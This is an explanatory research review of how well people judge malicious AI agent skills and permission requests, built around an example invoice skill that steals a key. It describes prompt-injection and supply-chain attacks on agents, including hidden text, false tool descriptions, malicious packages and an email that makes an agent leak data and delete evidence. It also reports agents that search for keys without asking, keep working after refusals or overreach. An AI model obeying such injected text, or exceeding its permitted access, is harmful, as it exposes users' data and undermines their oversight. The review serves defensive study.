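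The study then left risky and suspicious skills out of its tests because the scanners it compared don't explicitly distinguish them. A test of people that left them out would lose some of the most common difficult cases, such as the powerful but benign skills that Pandey and colleagues found.

Keeping them in means deciding how to score them. Suppose that 8 of the 20 benign skills in the earlier example request far more access than their task needs, and that reviewer A rejected 2 of these and reviewer B rejected all 8. If rejecting these skills is scored as correct, there are 28 skills to reject and 12 to accept. A then has a hit rate of 16/28 and a false-alarm rate of 4/12, which gives a d' of about 0.61. B has a hit rate of 26/28 and a false-alarm rate of 6/12, which gives a d' of about 1.47. B now looks like a much better judge than A, although neither reviewer's decisions have changed.

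Participants could choose to install a skill as it is, install it with narrower access, or refuse it. Two separate scores could measure how well they judge malice and how well they judge the authority a skill requests, since a participant might do well on only one. The malice score would compare how often participants refuse malicious skills with how often they refuse honest, properly limited ones. The authority score would compare their responses to honest skills that request too much access with their responses to honest, properly limited ones. Either narrowing or refusing an excessive skill would count as a hit.

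The answer key also has to specify the task. According to Guo and colleagues, malicious skills are hard to detect because doing so requires judging whether the advertised task justifies the authority and actions that the skill requests. Security tools are an extreme case. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* notes that whether a skill for simulated attacks counts as malicious depends on the context. At least two experts should therefore read every file with the invoice task in mind and agree on the key before anyone takes the test. If they can't agree about a version, the researchers should analyse it separately or replace it.

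### Why test results may not match decisions at home

People judge better when they know what the test is about. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 participants played the role of someone managing 50 emails, and only half of them knew that it was a phishing study. The informed half handled phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing emails from real ones, not just readier to call an email phishing. This makes the effect hard to correct afterwards, because the hint changes the ability that researchers want to measure. *The design of phishing studies* (Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, 2015), which appears to discuss the same experiment, names both priming and the choice of emails as limits on how far such results generalise.

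Judging forty skills in a row would also hint to participants that the study is about security, even if the invitation avoided the word. The invoice test could instead show each participant a single version and calculate H and F for the whole group. With 320 people seeing a malicious version and 320 a benign one, the standard error of a d' near 1 would be about 0.1. The result would describe the group, not any one person. Stanislaw and Todorov also caution researchers to combine data only from people with similar sensitivity and bias, so beginners and software developers would need separate groups.

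A test in which half the skills are malicious also differs from a real registry. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* acknowledges the same problem with using equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, and explains that realistic proportions would require participants to judge far more emails. At a prevalence of 1.9%, one participant would have to judge more than 1,000 skills to see 20 malicious ones.

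Prevalence mainly affects the threshold. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, changing the share of fakes had no significant effect on d' but shifted the criterion. The study describes the criterion as more liberal when fakes were rare, which here seems to mean that participants accepted IDs more readily. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found a very large effect of prevalence on c and a smaller one on d', so prevalence can also affect sensitivity. A hit rate from a test in which half the skills are malicious therefore probably overstates how many attacks people would stop when attacks are rare. Showing each participant only one skill partly solves this, because nobody can learn during the session that half the skills are malicious.

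In the videotaping study, filming participants also shifted their criterion slightly. Researchers who record screens in the invoice test should therefore record them in every group and expect some effect on how readily people refuse.

Participants who use a fictional firm's key have nothing of their own to lose. Prizes can make them try harder, and *Email fraud* offered a cash draw for the three most accurate scores. But a prize for accuracy penalizes a missed attack and a needless refusal equally, which encourages people to use a different threshold for refusing than they would at home. Paying participants to finish the invoice task quickly, and deducting a larger sum if a decoy key left the laptop, would imitate real stakes more closely. But telling them about the deduction in advance would reveal the study's purpose, so researchers can't fully combine realistic stakes with unsuspecting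 participants.

Expertise may improve sensitivity without changing the criterion. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't predict their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the shift that recommendations cause, but their participants were all lay people, so that conclusion goes too far. The invoice test should include people who install software for a living as well as people like the owner, with questions about their experience only after the task.

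Even a well-designed test may not predict what happens on people's own computers. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) gave a phishing detection task to members of a long-running study that logged activity on their home machines. Scores correlated with the security habits people said they intended to follow, but were unrelated to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses in the logs. This result doesn't make the scores meaningless, because malware can reach a computer in many ways that don't involve judging emails. It is a reason to follow participants in the invoice test for some weeks and see which skills they install when nobody has given them a task.

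## How do people decide whether to allow an agent's request?

Researchers have asked people how they answer an agent's requests in general, but nobody seems to have followed users for weeks to see which skills they install. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see how common the same habits were. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

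Most of the interviewees used agents every day and had worked in IT for at least six years, so they probably know far more about commands and packages than the owner of a small firm. The survey also asked about permission requests in general, not skills, so its results may not fully apply to invoice-fetch.

### What practitioners check

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% check which file the request names, 25.2% look mainly at the command or title, and 20.6% approve by default. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could report several habits. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of respondents claimed close attention without claiming to read carefully.

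Many practitioners also check the agent's work afterwards. Of the 115 respondents, 73.9% review its changes by hand and 67.0% look at its logs or the reasoning it displays. With invoice-fetch, these checks would reveal a wrong total or an altered file. They would come too late to prevent the theft of a key, and the logs might not show where the script had sent it.

People may also overestimate how much they understand. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do. But when interviewees had to explain it in their own words, almost half described partial understanding or none. One reported understanding "only observable things".

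### What makes them more or less careful

The table gives the main answers from the 107 respondents.

| Reported reaction | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checks more carefully | Writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges | 76.6% |
| | An unexpected request | 63.6% |
| | Working for an employer and not on a personal project | 30.8% |
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
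| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| | A tool or vendor the respondent trusts | 57.0% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | A request that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

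Familiarity makes people less careful. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, read nothing and only tested whether the result ran. Studies of Android permissions from 2012 and 2015 similarly found that phone users paid limited attention to requests, understood them poorly and had preferences that depended on the context.

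There is less evidence on installing packages. Interviewees mentioned package installation, unfamiliar commands and access outside the project's folder as requests they are less likely to allow. One named installing dependencies when asked what deserved more attention. Another would be "very, very extremely careful" about installing drivers or changing system settings, and would probably make such changes without the agent. Salerno and colleagues report no survey figure for packages, so it is unclear how many practitioners share this caution.

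### The same rules applied to invoice-fetch

Some of these rules would protect the accounting firm's owner. If invoice-fetch asks for administrator rights, more than half of the respondents would refuse, rightly, since adding up invoices doesn't require such access. The same rule would have helped against the ClawHavoc malware, which asked for the system password.

The rule against sharing sensitive data is harder to apply. The accounting service requires a key, so someone who followed the rule literally would reject the legitimate copy of invoice-fetch as well as the malicious one. The rule also doesn't help if nobody asks the user for the key. When the key is already in an environment variable, the prompt may show only a setup script, so respondents who would never share a password might still approve the command that steals the key.

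The preference for read-only access has a similar weakness, because read access matters most when the data is secret. The preference makes sense for someone worried about damaged files, since a program that can't write can't delete anything.

Trust in an agent's vendor isn't enough reason to allow a skill's request. The owner may have used her agent for a year without trouble, but a stranger wrote the skill. When the permission prompt comes from her familiar agent, she could easily mistake the stranger's request for the agent's own.

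### When a request fits the task

Two thirds of respondents were less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task. Checking whether a request fits the task is useful for someone who can't read code. An owner who asked for last month's invoices can refuse if the agent asks for her photographs or her browser's saved passwords. The check also helps against mistakes, such as an agent that starts correcting invoices when she only wanted a total.

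Checking whether a request fits the task works less well for the steps in between. The owner knows what result she wants but probably not which programs the agent needs to produce it. The skill's author supplies that information in SKILL.md, so a malicious author can make a harmful step seem necessary. For example, the instructions in the ClawHavoc skills made the fake helper program appear to fit the task perfectly.

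The rule can also lead her to refuse something harmless. If she thinks of the task as adding eleven numbers, a library for reading PDF files may look unrelated, even though the invoices are PDFs.

### An experiment on sharing data with an agent

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well people judge what a task needs. The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and removed two for invalid answers. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with a particular tool. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

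The scenarios covered eight areas of life, 21 tools and many kinds of data. In five of the 20 questions, the agent also requested data the task didn't need. The researchers began with questions about privacy to make participants more cautious, and every permission question warned that the agent or its tools might collect too much. People using an agent to get work done receive no such reminders, so they may be less careful than these participants.

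Participants' decisions varied greatly by area of life. They chose "always" for 55.6% of decisions about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance, and "never" for 2.9% and 16.9% respectively. When participants were cautious about finance, they mostly wanted to be asked again. They allowed about three quarters of requests involving the banking tool, but two thirds of those approvals were for one time only. Unlike a one-time approval, a stored accounting key stays available to the skill for later tasks.

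Participants' decisions also depended on the kind of data. They withheld a social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task needed it, but shared the name of an online workspace, which sounded harmless, in 88.9% of cases where the tool had no use for it. They disagreed most about account credentials and employment details, splitting almost evenly on both (the standard deviation for each was 0.498, and the maximum for a yes-or-no decision is 0.5).

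That split is hard to reconcile with the 61.7% of practitioners who would never allow access to sensitive data. The two groups differ, and "sensitive data" covers more than credentials. But people may also hold a firm rule in general and relax it when a specific task seems to require that.

Some participants were more cautious when the agent asked for unnecessary data. On questions with only necessary data, 32% of participants did not choose "never" even once. On questions that included unnecessary data, this fell to 21.2%. The share who did not choose "always" even once rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, but this is weaker evidence because only five questions included unnecessary data, which gave participants fewer chances to choose "always".

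Wu and colleagues asked participants to select the data they thought the agent would need for a task, then compared their selections with a list, drawn up for each tool, of the data the task did need. This comparison is the most useful result for judging skills.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often participants shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
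| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

Participants who thought data was necessary shared it almost as often when they were wrong (78%) as when they were right (89%). When the task didn't need the data, believing that it did was associated with twice as much sharing. Judging whether a request fits the task therefore protects people only to the extent that they understand the task. An attacker who makes a setup step look necessary can overcome much of the user's resistance.

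Wu and colleagues interpret the 78% as a sign that many users believe the agent even when it is wrong. That may be partly true, but the table groups requests by what participants believed, and some participants may have made the same mistake as the agent independently. The researchers also didn't assign these beliefs at random. Data that looks necessary may be less sensitive on average, which could itself make people more willing to share it.

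The experiment used imaginary requests for data, and nobody had to decide whether to run a stranger's code. Judging a setup script is probably harder, because most people have some idea why an airline needs a date of birth, but few know whether a program for reading invoices needs a separate converter.

### What approval rates can show

The answers so far come from surveys, interviews and imagined scenarios. Product records show what people actually do, but usually not why. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, which leaves most approvals to an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August.

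A high approval rate doesn't show that people are making mistakes, because most requests may be legitimate. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 990 of them, or 99%. A user who approves 93% refuses 70 requests, which could include all 10 harmful ones or none. To judge that user's decisions, researchers need to know which requests were harmful, as they do for the hit and false-alarm rates described earlier.

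Anthropic also compares these prompts with plans, in which Claude Code describes what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, so they are willing to say no to the agent. The comparison is only suggestive, because a user can reject a safe plan if she wants the work done differently, while a request to run one command gives her much less to disagree with.

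The approval rates also leave out requests that nobody sees. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every Python or JavaScript program. If the owner had such a rule, the setup script for invoice-fetch could run without a prompt, and her decision would not appear in the 93% or the 97%.

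Salerno and colleagues' respondents seem more careful than this, since 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. But the two sources cover different people and different questions, so the gap doesn't show how much people exaggerate. Anthropic's numbers also come from its own records, and it published them to justify replacing manual approval as the default.

Experienced users may be shifting their attention from approving each action to watching the agent work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on another Anthropic study, based on millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more. In the survey, too, 69.2% said that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Interrupting can be a sensible way to supervise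 a long task whose mistakes are visible, but it gives little protection against a script that sends away a key in less than a second and then prints "Setup complete".

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so approving them is usually right, and after a while people approve without reading. In a test by Anthropic, testers became less likely to block a dangerous command the more prompts they had already seen. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" removed the benefit of using an agent. Some people then turn the prompts off.

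Repeated approval is a poor guide to what someone wants. An owner who has clicked "allow" thirty times in one morning may trust the agent or may be in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat such clicks as a lasting preference.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when this kind of review fails. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, such as deleted home folders, overwritten source code and leaked keys. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any effect.

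Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. A few reports had both problems. Users in the first group never saw the harmful request, so reading more carefully at that moment couldn't have helped them. If they made a mistake, it was turning off the prompts earlier.

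The second group is closer to the invoice case. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, a short command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. They also describe a hypothetical project with a malicious dependency. When the user builds the project, the dependency secretly reads her login key and changes her shell settings, but the prompt shows only the build command. A user who reads every word of such a prompt learns no more than one who skims it, so it would be unfair to blame her approval on fatigue.

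The 290 reports can't show how often approval leads to harm, because they include only cases in which something went wrong or could have. Nobody knows how many requests people approved safely. People are also more likely to report a wiped disk than a small mistake. An AI agent helped label the causes, but the researchers labelled the first 100 reports themselves and reviewed the rest.

The reports also suggest why experience may not teach people to be more careful with secrets. Where the user's awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately and 8% never noticed it. The unnoticed cases typically involved stolen credentials. A user who loses a folder has a reason to read the next prompt, but if invoice-fetch steals her key and still returns the correct total, she learns only that approving it worked.

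### Access that users decide at setup

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what it asked to do. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. In another case, recorded by Anthropic, an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other keys without asking the user. If the owner's laptop holds several keys, her answer about one may not protect the rest.

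What the agent can access therefore matters a great deal, and users often decide this before they have a particular task for it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 73,093 Reddit posts and comments written between January and April 2026 by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. A language model sorted them by what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent was involved and what happened. The researchers then read 240 excerpts closely.

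In the excerpts about risk, users mostly described the access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. When they installed OpenClaw, they chose which files, credentials and networks it could reach, and these choices applied to every later task. One user was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another ran it on a rented server so it couldn't reach personal files. Both decisions would limit a malicious skill even if the user never noticed anything wrong with it.

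Other users kept giving the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number for it and a debit card "with access to capital". Ma and colleagues found that such users were usually pleased with what the agent could now do on its own. Such an owner might add an accounting key to make the agent more useful, without considering that skills she installs later may be able to use the same key.

Some users saw repeated approval requests as a fault. One asked how to stop a computer from asking permission for things they had already told the agent to do, and worried that the setup was wrong. Another found that the approval windows never appeared on a machine without a screen. Users were happier with limits they had set in advance, such as one person's rule that "nothing sends without a human".

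These posts show what some users chose to write about, and the same person may have written several. Only 20 of the excerpts that the researchers read closely came from posts about risky access, so they can't show how many OpenClaw users think carefully about such access at setup. The language model also made labeling errors, and human reviewers measured them only on the 400 posts used to develop the categories.

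Setup may still be the best time for the firm's owner to decide. Before she connects the accounting service, she has only one request to consider and can choose the narrower key.

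## How often do people notice a compromised or overreaching agent?

Even with a read-only key, the owner would want to notice if an attacker compromised her agent or if the agent overreached on its own. In experiments, people rarely noticed a compromised agent. When a prompt truthfully described each action, they stopped more than half of an agent's overreach but still approved much of it.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

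In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people recruited through Prolific on HAT-Lab, a platform where people do office and everyday tasks with an AI agent. The platform has realistic materials such as a working mailbox and downloadable CVs. Nine in ten participants had a university degree, about half used language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

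A short tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks. Each participant did three of the nine tasks, and every task contained an attack. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the attacks worked 98.9% of the time in tests run beforehand. A newer model might resist more of them, but that wouldn't make people better at noticing the ones that succeed.

The table describes the nine attacks. The checks in the last column are suggestions and not part of the experiment.

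| Participant's task | What the attack did | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Invisible text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" for "University" | Reading the letters |
| Pick a job candidate | Invisible text in a CV exaggerated one candidate's qualifications | Comparing the CV with the agent's summary |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score | Adding up the answers |
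| Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code misled the agent about its quality | Reading the comments |
| Answer a question with sources | A web page made the agent switch off its search tool and invent citations | Opening the citations |
| Find a library for a new function | A false guide in the agent's knowledge base made it recommend a malicious Python package | Looking up the package and its publisher |
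| Book a medical appointment and a flight | The agent copied private health details into the flight booking | Reading the booking |
| Reply to emails | A malicious email made the agent send out personal data and then delete the evidence | Almost none afterwards |
| Choose a ride | A false tool description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's price | Asking the competitor for its price |

### What do 8.6% and 2.7% measure?

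A questionnaire about each task asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted "Yes" and "Unsure" as perceiving a risk. If a participant also described the attack correctly, they counted that as accurate identification. Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, the perception rate was 8.6% and the identification rate 2.7%. (One passage of the study calls the 2.7% a perception rate, which is a slip.)

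The study presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, but judging by its tables, it appears to be a share of tasks. The 183 people in the disclaimer group did three tasks each, or 549 in total. They reported something unusual in 47 of these (8.6%) and correctly described the attack in 15. Across all the groups, including those with stronger warnings, participants reported something unusual in 128 of 909 tasks (14.1%). Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) perceived an attack, apparently in at least one of their three tasks. A participant's chance of becoming suspicious at some point was therefore higher than 8.6%, but still low.

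We can't tell from these numbers how well people distinguish a compromised agent from a healthy one. Every task included an attack, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. In 32 of the 47 reports from the disclaimer group, the participant didn't correctly describe the attack. Some of these participants may have noticed a symptom of it, and others may have been complaining about an ordinary AI mistake.

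The questionnaire may also have given participants a hint. The published example, for the cover letters, ends by revealing the attack and asking how severe it was, so someone who had just read it had good reason to answer "Unsure" about the next task. Some attacks, though, left very little to notice. A participant who accepted the inflated ride price wasn't necessarily careless, since the agent's comparison looked sound and the false tool description wasn't visible.

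The same problem affects the study's conclusion that people recognise a risky task but don't act more carefully. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. If they gave that rating after reading what the attack had done, as in the published example, the rating doesn't show what they were thinking while they worked.

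### The software tasks

Of the nine tasks, the library task is the closest to the invoice case. Participants had the complete code of an open-source program and asked the agent which package to add for a new function. The false guide led the agent to recommend a malicious package called deepseek-ai, whose name resembles that of the AI company DeepSeek. To catch this, a participant had to doubt a package that seemed to suit the task and look up who had published it.

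None of the IT professionals reported anything unusual, compared with 8.1% of the general users. In the code assessment, where the misleading comment was in the file itself, the professionals noticed 9.1% of the time and the general users 13.5%. Professionals also noticed less often across all the tasks, whichever warning they saw.

Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". In their explanation, experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output but assume the agent produced it honestly. A programmer might be satisfied after checking that the package has the right function and that the suggested code would run. The better she is at these checks, the more confident she may feel, even though they don't cover where the package came from. Being "more focused on solving problems" led one IT professional to miss the risk alerts.

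This explanation is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence that experts do worse. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise didn't visibly help. The percentages for the library task are consistent with 0 of 22 professionals and 3 of 37 general users noticing the attack. If expertise made no difference and three of these 59 people noticed, all three would be general users about a quarter of the time. Over all the tasks and warnings, professionals noticed 44 of 357 attacks (12.3%) and general users 84 of 552 (15.2%), a gap that could also be due to chance. General users might also answer "Unsure" more readily about code they don't understand, which the scoring would count as noticing an attack.

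A smaller study also suggests that security training offers limited protection. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with such training, to solve two programming problems with ChatGPT. For eight participants, the researchers had changed a setting that adds hidden instructions to every request. For the other 13, they used a malicious browser extension to alter the code that ChatGPT returned.

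Seven of the eight handed in code with both planted security flaws, and 10 of the 13 also missed both. Only two of the 21 participants reported anything odd. One thought the site lacked a secure connection but still handed in vulnerable code. The other noticed strange pasted text, blamed it on the previous participant, and handed in clean code.

Seventeen of the 21 participants had at least probably considered that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but 13 had rarely or never considered that its answers could be malicious. Those 13 tended to miss more flaws. With 21 people and several correlations tested, this could be a coincidence, but it would make sense, because someone who expects only mistakes will mostly check whether the code works.

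Neither study shows how often people would accept a malicious skill. In HAT-Lab's library task, participants were scored on whether they found a recommendation unusual, not on whether they would have installed the package. They saw no registry page or install prompt. Ryu and colleagues set up the malicious extension themselves, so their participants never had to decide whether to trust it.

The ride task resembles what happens after an agent installs a malicious skill. The agent followed a malicious instruction in a tool's description, much as it would follow one in SKILL.md, and gave the user a plausible result. Participants in the disclaimer group noticed this 7.9% of the time. An owner might notice a stolen key even less often, because a false price is at least visible on the screen.

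### Do careful people notice more?

People who said before the experiment that they often double-check AI output noticed 8.3% of the attacks, and those who check less often noticed 8.2%. Confidence in spotting problems made no clear difference either. These results fit the gap between the careful habits people report and what they can actually explain about their agents. (This analysis counts 75 noticed attacks and not 128, perhaps because it leaves out the "Unsure" answers.)

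Having heard of or experienced problems with AI systems mattered somewhat more. Participants who had, or weren't sure, noticed 9.5% of the attacks, compared with 5.0% for the rest. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6%, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. That gap is hard to dismiss, but it concerns education in general rather than knowledge of software.

The strongest predictors of noticing an attack were low trust in the agent during the task and a feeling that its output didn't meet expectations. Each made participants more than three times as likely to notice. Li and colleagues take this as support for a sceptical "security mindset". But participants rated their trust after seeing the output, so they may have trusted the agent less because they had noticed something strange.

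### Three kinds of warning

Each participant received one of three warnings. The first was the general disclaimer at the start, which only 24% of that group noticed. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every answer. The third was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

The perception rate was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Accurate identification rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. The alert's advantage over the reminder could be due to chance, but both did clearly better than the disclaimer.

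There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The study reports groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in its methods but 183, 60 and 60 in its results, and the second set fits the percentages better. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups that unequal, so they may have differed in more than the warning. The study also had no attack-free tasks, so we can't tell how much the alert simply made people more likely to say "Yes".

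The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Perception rate with the disclaimer | Perception rate with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choose a ride | 7.9% | 15% |
| Reply to emails | 9.3% | 15% |

Each percentage in the last column seems to come from only 20 people, so 15% means three of them. Still, Li and colleagues give a convincing explanation. Participants can check an alert about a citation by clicking on the citation, but to check an alert about a ride they have to reconstruct a whole price comparison. A vague alert about invoice-fetch would probably also be hard to check, because the owner would have to read the script or record its network traffic to find out where her key went.

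Even with the alert, participants reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks. HAT-Lab also assumed a system that can recognise suspicious output, which an ordinary user may not have.

Some participants trusted the agent more because of the warnings. Among people who missed the attacks, those who saw the reminder or the alert often reported a larger rise in trust than those who saw the disclaimer. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attacks also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed one (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5), so good ratings for a warning are weak evidence that it works.

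### Does experiencing an attack teach people?

Among participants who had the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. Some participants also replaced a general worry about privacy with a specific one, such as data leaking as it passes between tools. Li and colleagues conclude that simulated attacks could train people, and compare HAT-Lab to a flight simulator.

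This is evidence about what participants intended to do. The researchers didn't test them again later, so nobody knows whether they became better at spotting attacks or just more suspicious of agents. Those who noticed an attack may also have been more cautious to begin with.

### Choosing the add-on in the first place

No experiment seems to cover a skill, plugin or package that an agent installs. The closest one, in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), covers MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent new tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

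The researchers built an imitation website listing MCP servers, some of them malicious. One offered weather information but also stole the user's keys for online services. The 20 participants first heard a standard introduction to agents and MCP, which 18 of them already knew something about. They then did three tasks on the site. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them about how they had decided, explained each attack, and asked how difficult and threatening it seemed.

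This design is closer to the registry than HAT-Lab is, because participants have to choose software from a stranger's description. But they choose without an agent that has already picked a candidate and is waiting to continue. The agent's recommendation could matter a great deal, as an AI system's did in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. With 20 people, any installation rate would also have a margin of error of roughly ±20 percentage points.

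### Eighteen actions, seven of them overreach

Users have a better chance to intervene when an overreaching agent asks before acting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from the United States who work outside the software industry. They resemble the owner more than HAT-Lab's participants do. Yan recruited them in August 2026 through UserTesting, which pays people to try out products.

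Participants supervised a simulated assistant for one day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and finished planning a trip. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking the ride for $35. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but didn't indicate whether it was part of the task.

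Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving each action.** Participants allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review.** A language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions of any other kind ran automatically.

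The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so people made the final decision about overreach under automated review too. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether people do better when the model has removed some of the routine prompts, not whether a model can replace their judgement.

| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
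| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some extra participants only for the standing-rules group, which weakens the random assignment, but the pattern was the same without those participants.

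The rules group blocked less overreach but didn't get more of the day's work done in return. Participants let the assistant complete 94.1% of the required actions when they had to approve each one and 96.9% with automated review. Completion was also high with standing rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

The day included both overreaching and required actions, so we can estimate sensitivity from it, which we can't do from HAT-Lab. People who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the overreach and 6% of the required actions. For the group, that gives a d' of roughly 1.8 and a c of roughly 0.7, which means they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but leaned towards approval.

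### Why did people approve so much overreach?

Most people with standing rules left the decision for later. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreaching actions triggered a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically, so about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

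Participants chose "ask me first" partly because the categories were broad. Someone who wants the assistant to book a ride can't forbid all spending, and someone who fears unwanted purchases won't allow all of it. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose to be asked about private information, even though every action in that category was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. They didn't know what would happen that day, and "ask me first" probably looked like the cautious choice.

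The table shows how often participants approved each overreaching action when they got a prompt about it.

| Overreaching action | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
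| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of these approvals weren't mistakes, because Yan defines overreach by the assigned task, not by what the participant wanted. A call to the airport is harmless, and a traveller may be glad of insurance she forgot to request. Unrequested actions that might be welcome are hard to refuse when people judge each prompt separately. Reading bank transactions sounds like sensible help with a travel budget, just as an unnecessary converter can seem useful for an invoice.

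Other approvals went against what participants had said earlier. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read private messages it hadn't been asked to touch. Participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned actions to which they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or found it easier to object to an action in general than to stop a helpful assistant mid-task.

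It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more than the others. The most cautious among them had blocked some actions with "never" and got no prompts about those, which would raise the approval rate for the remaining prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped, 60% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the rules group saw far fewer prompts than the group asked about each action, and about as many as the group with automated review.

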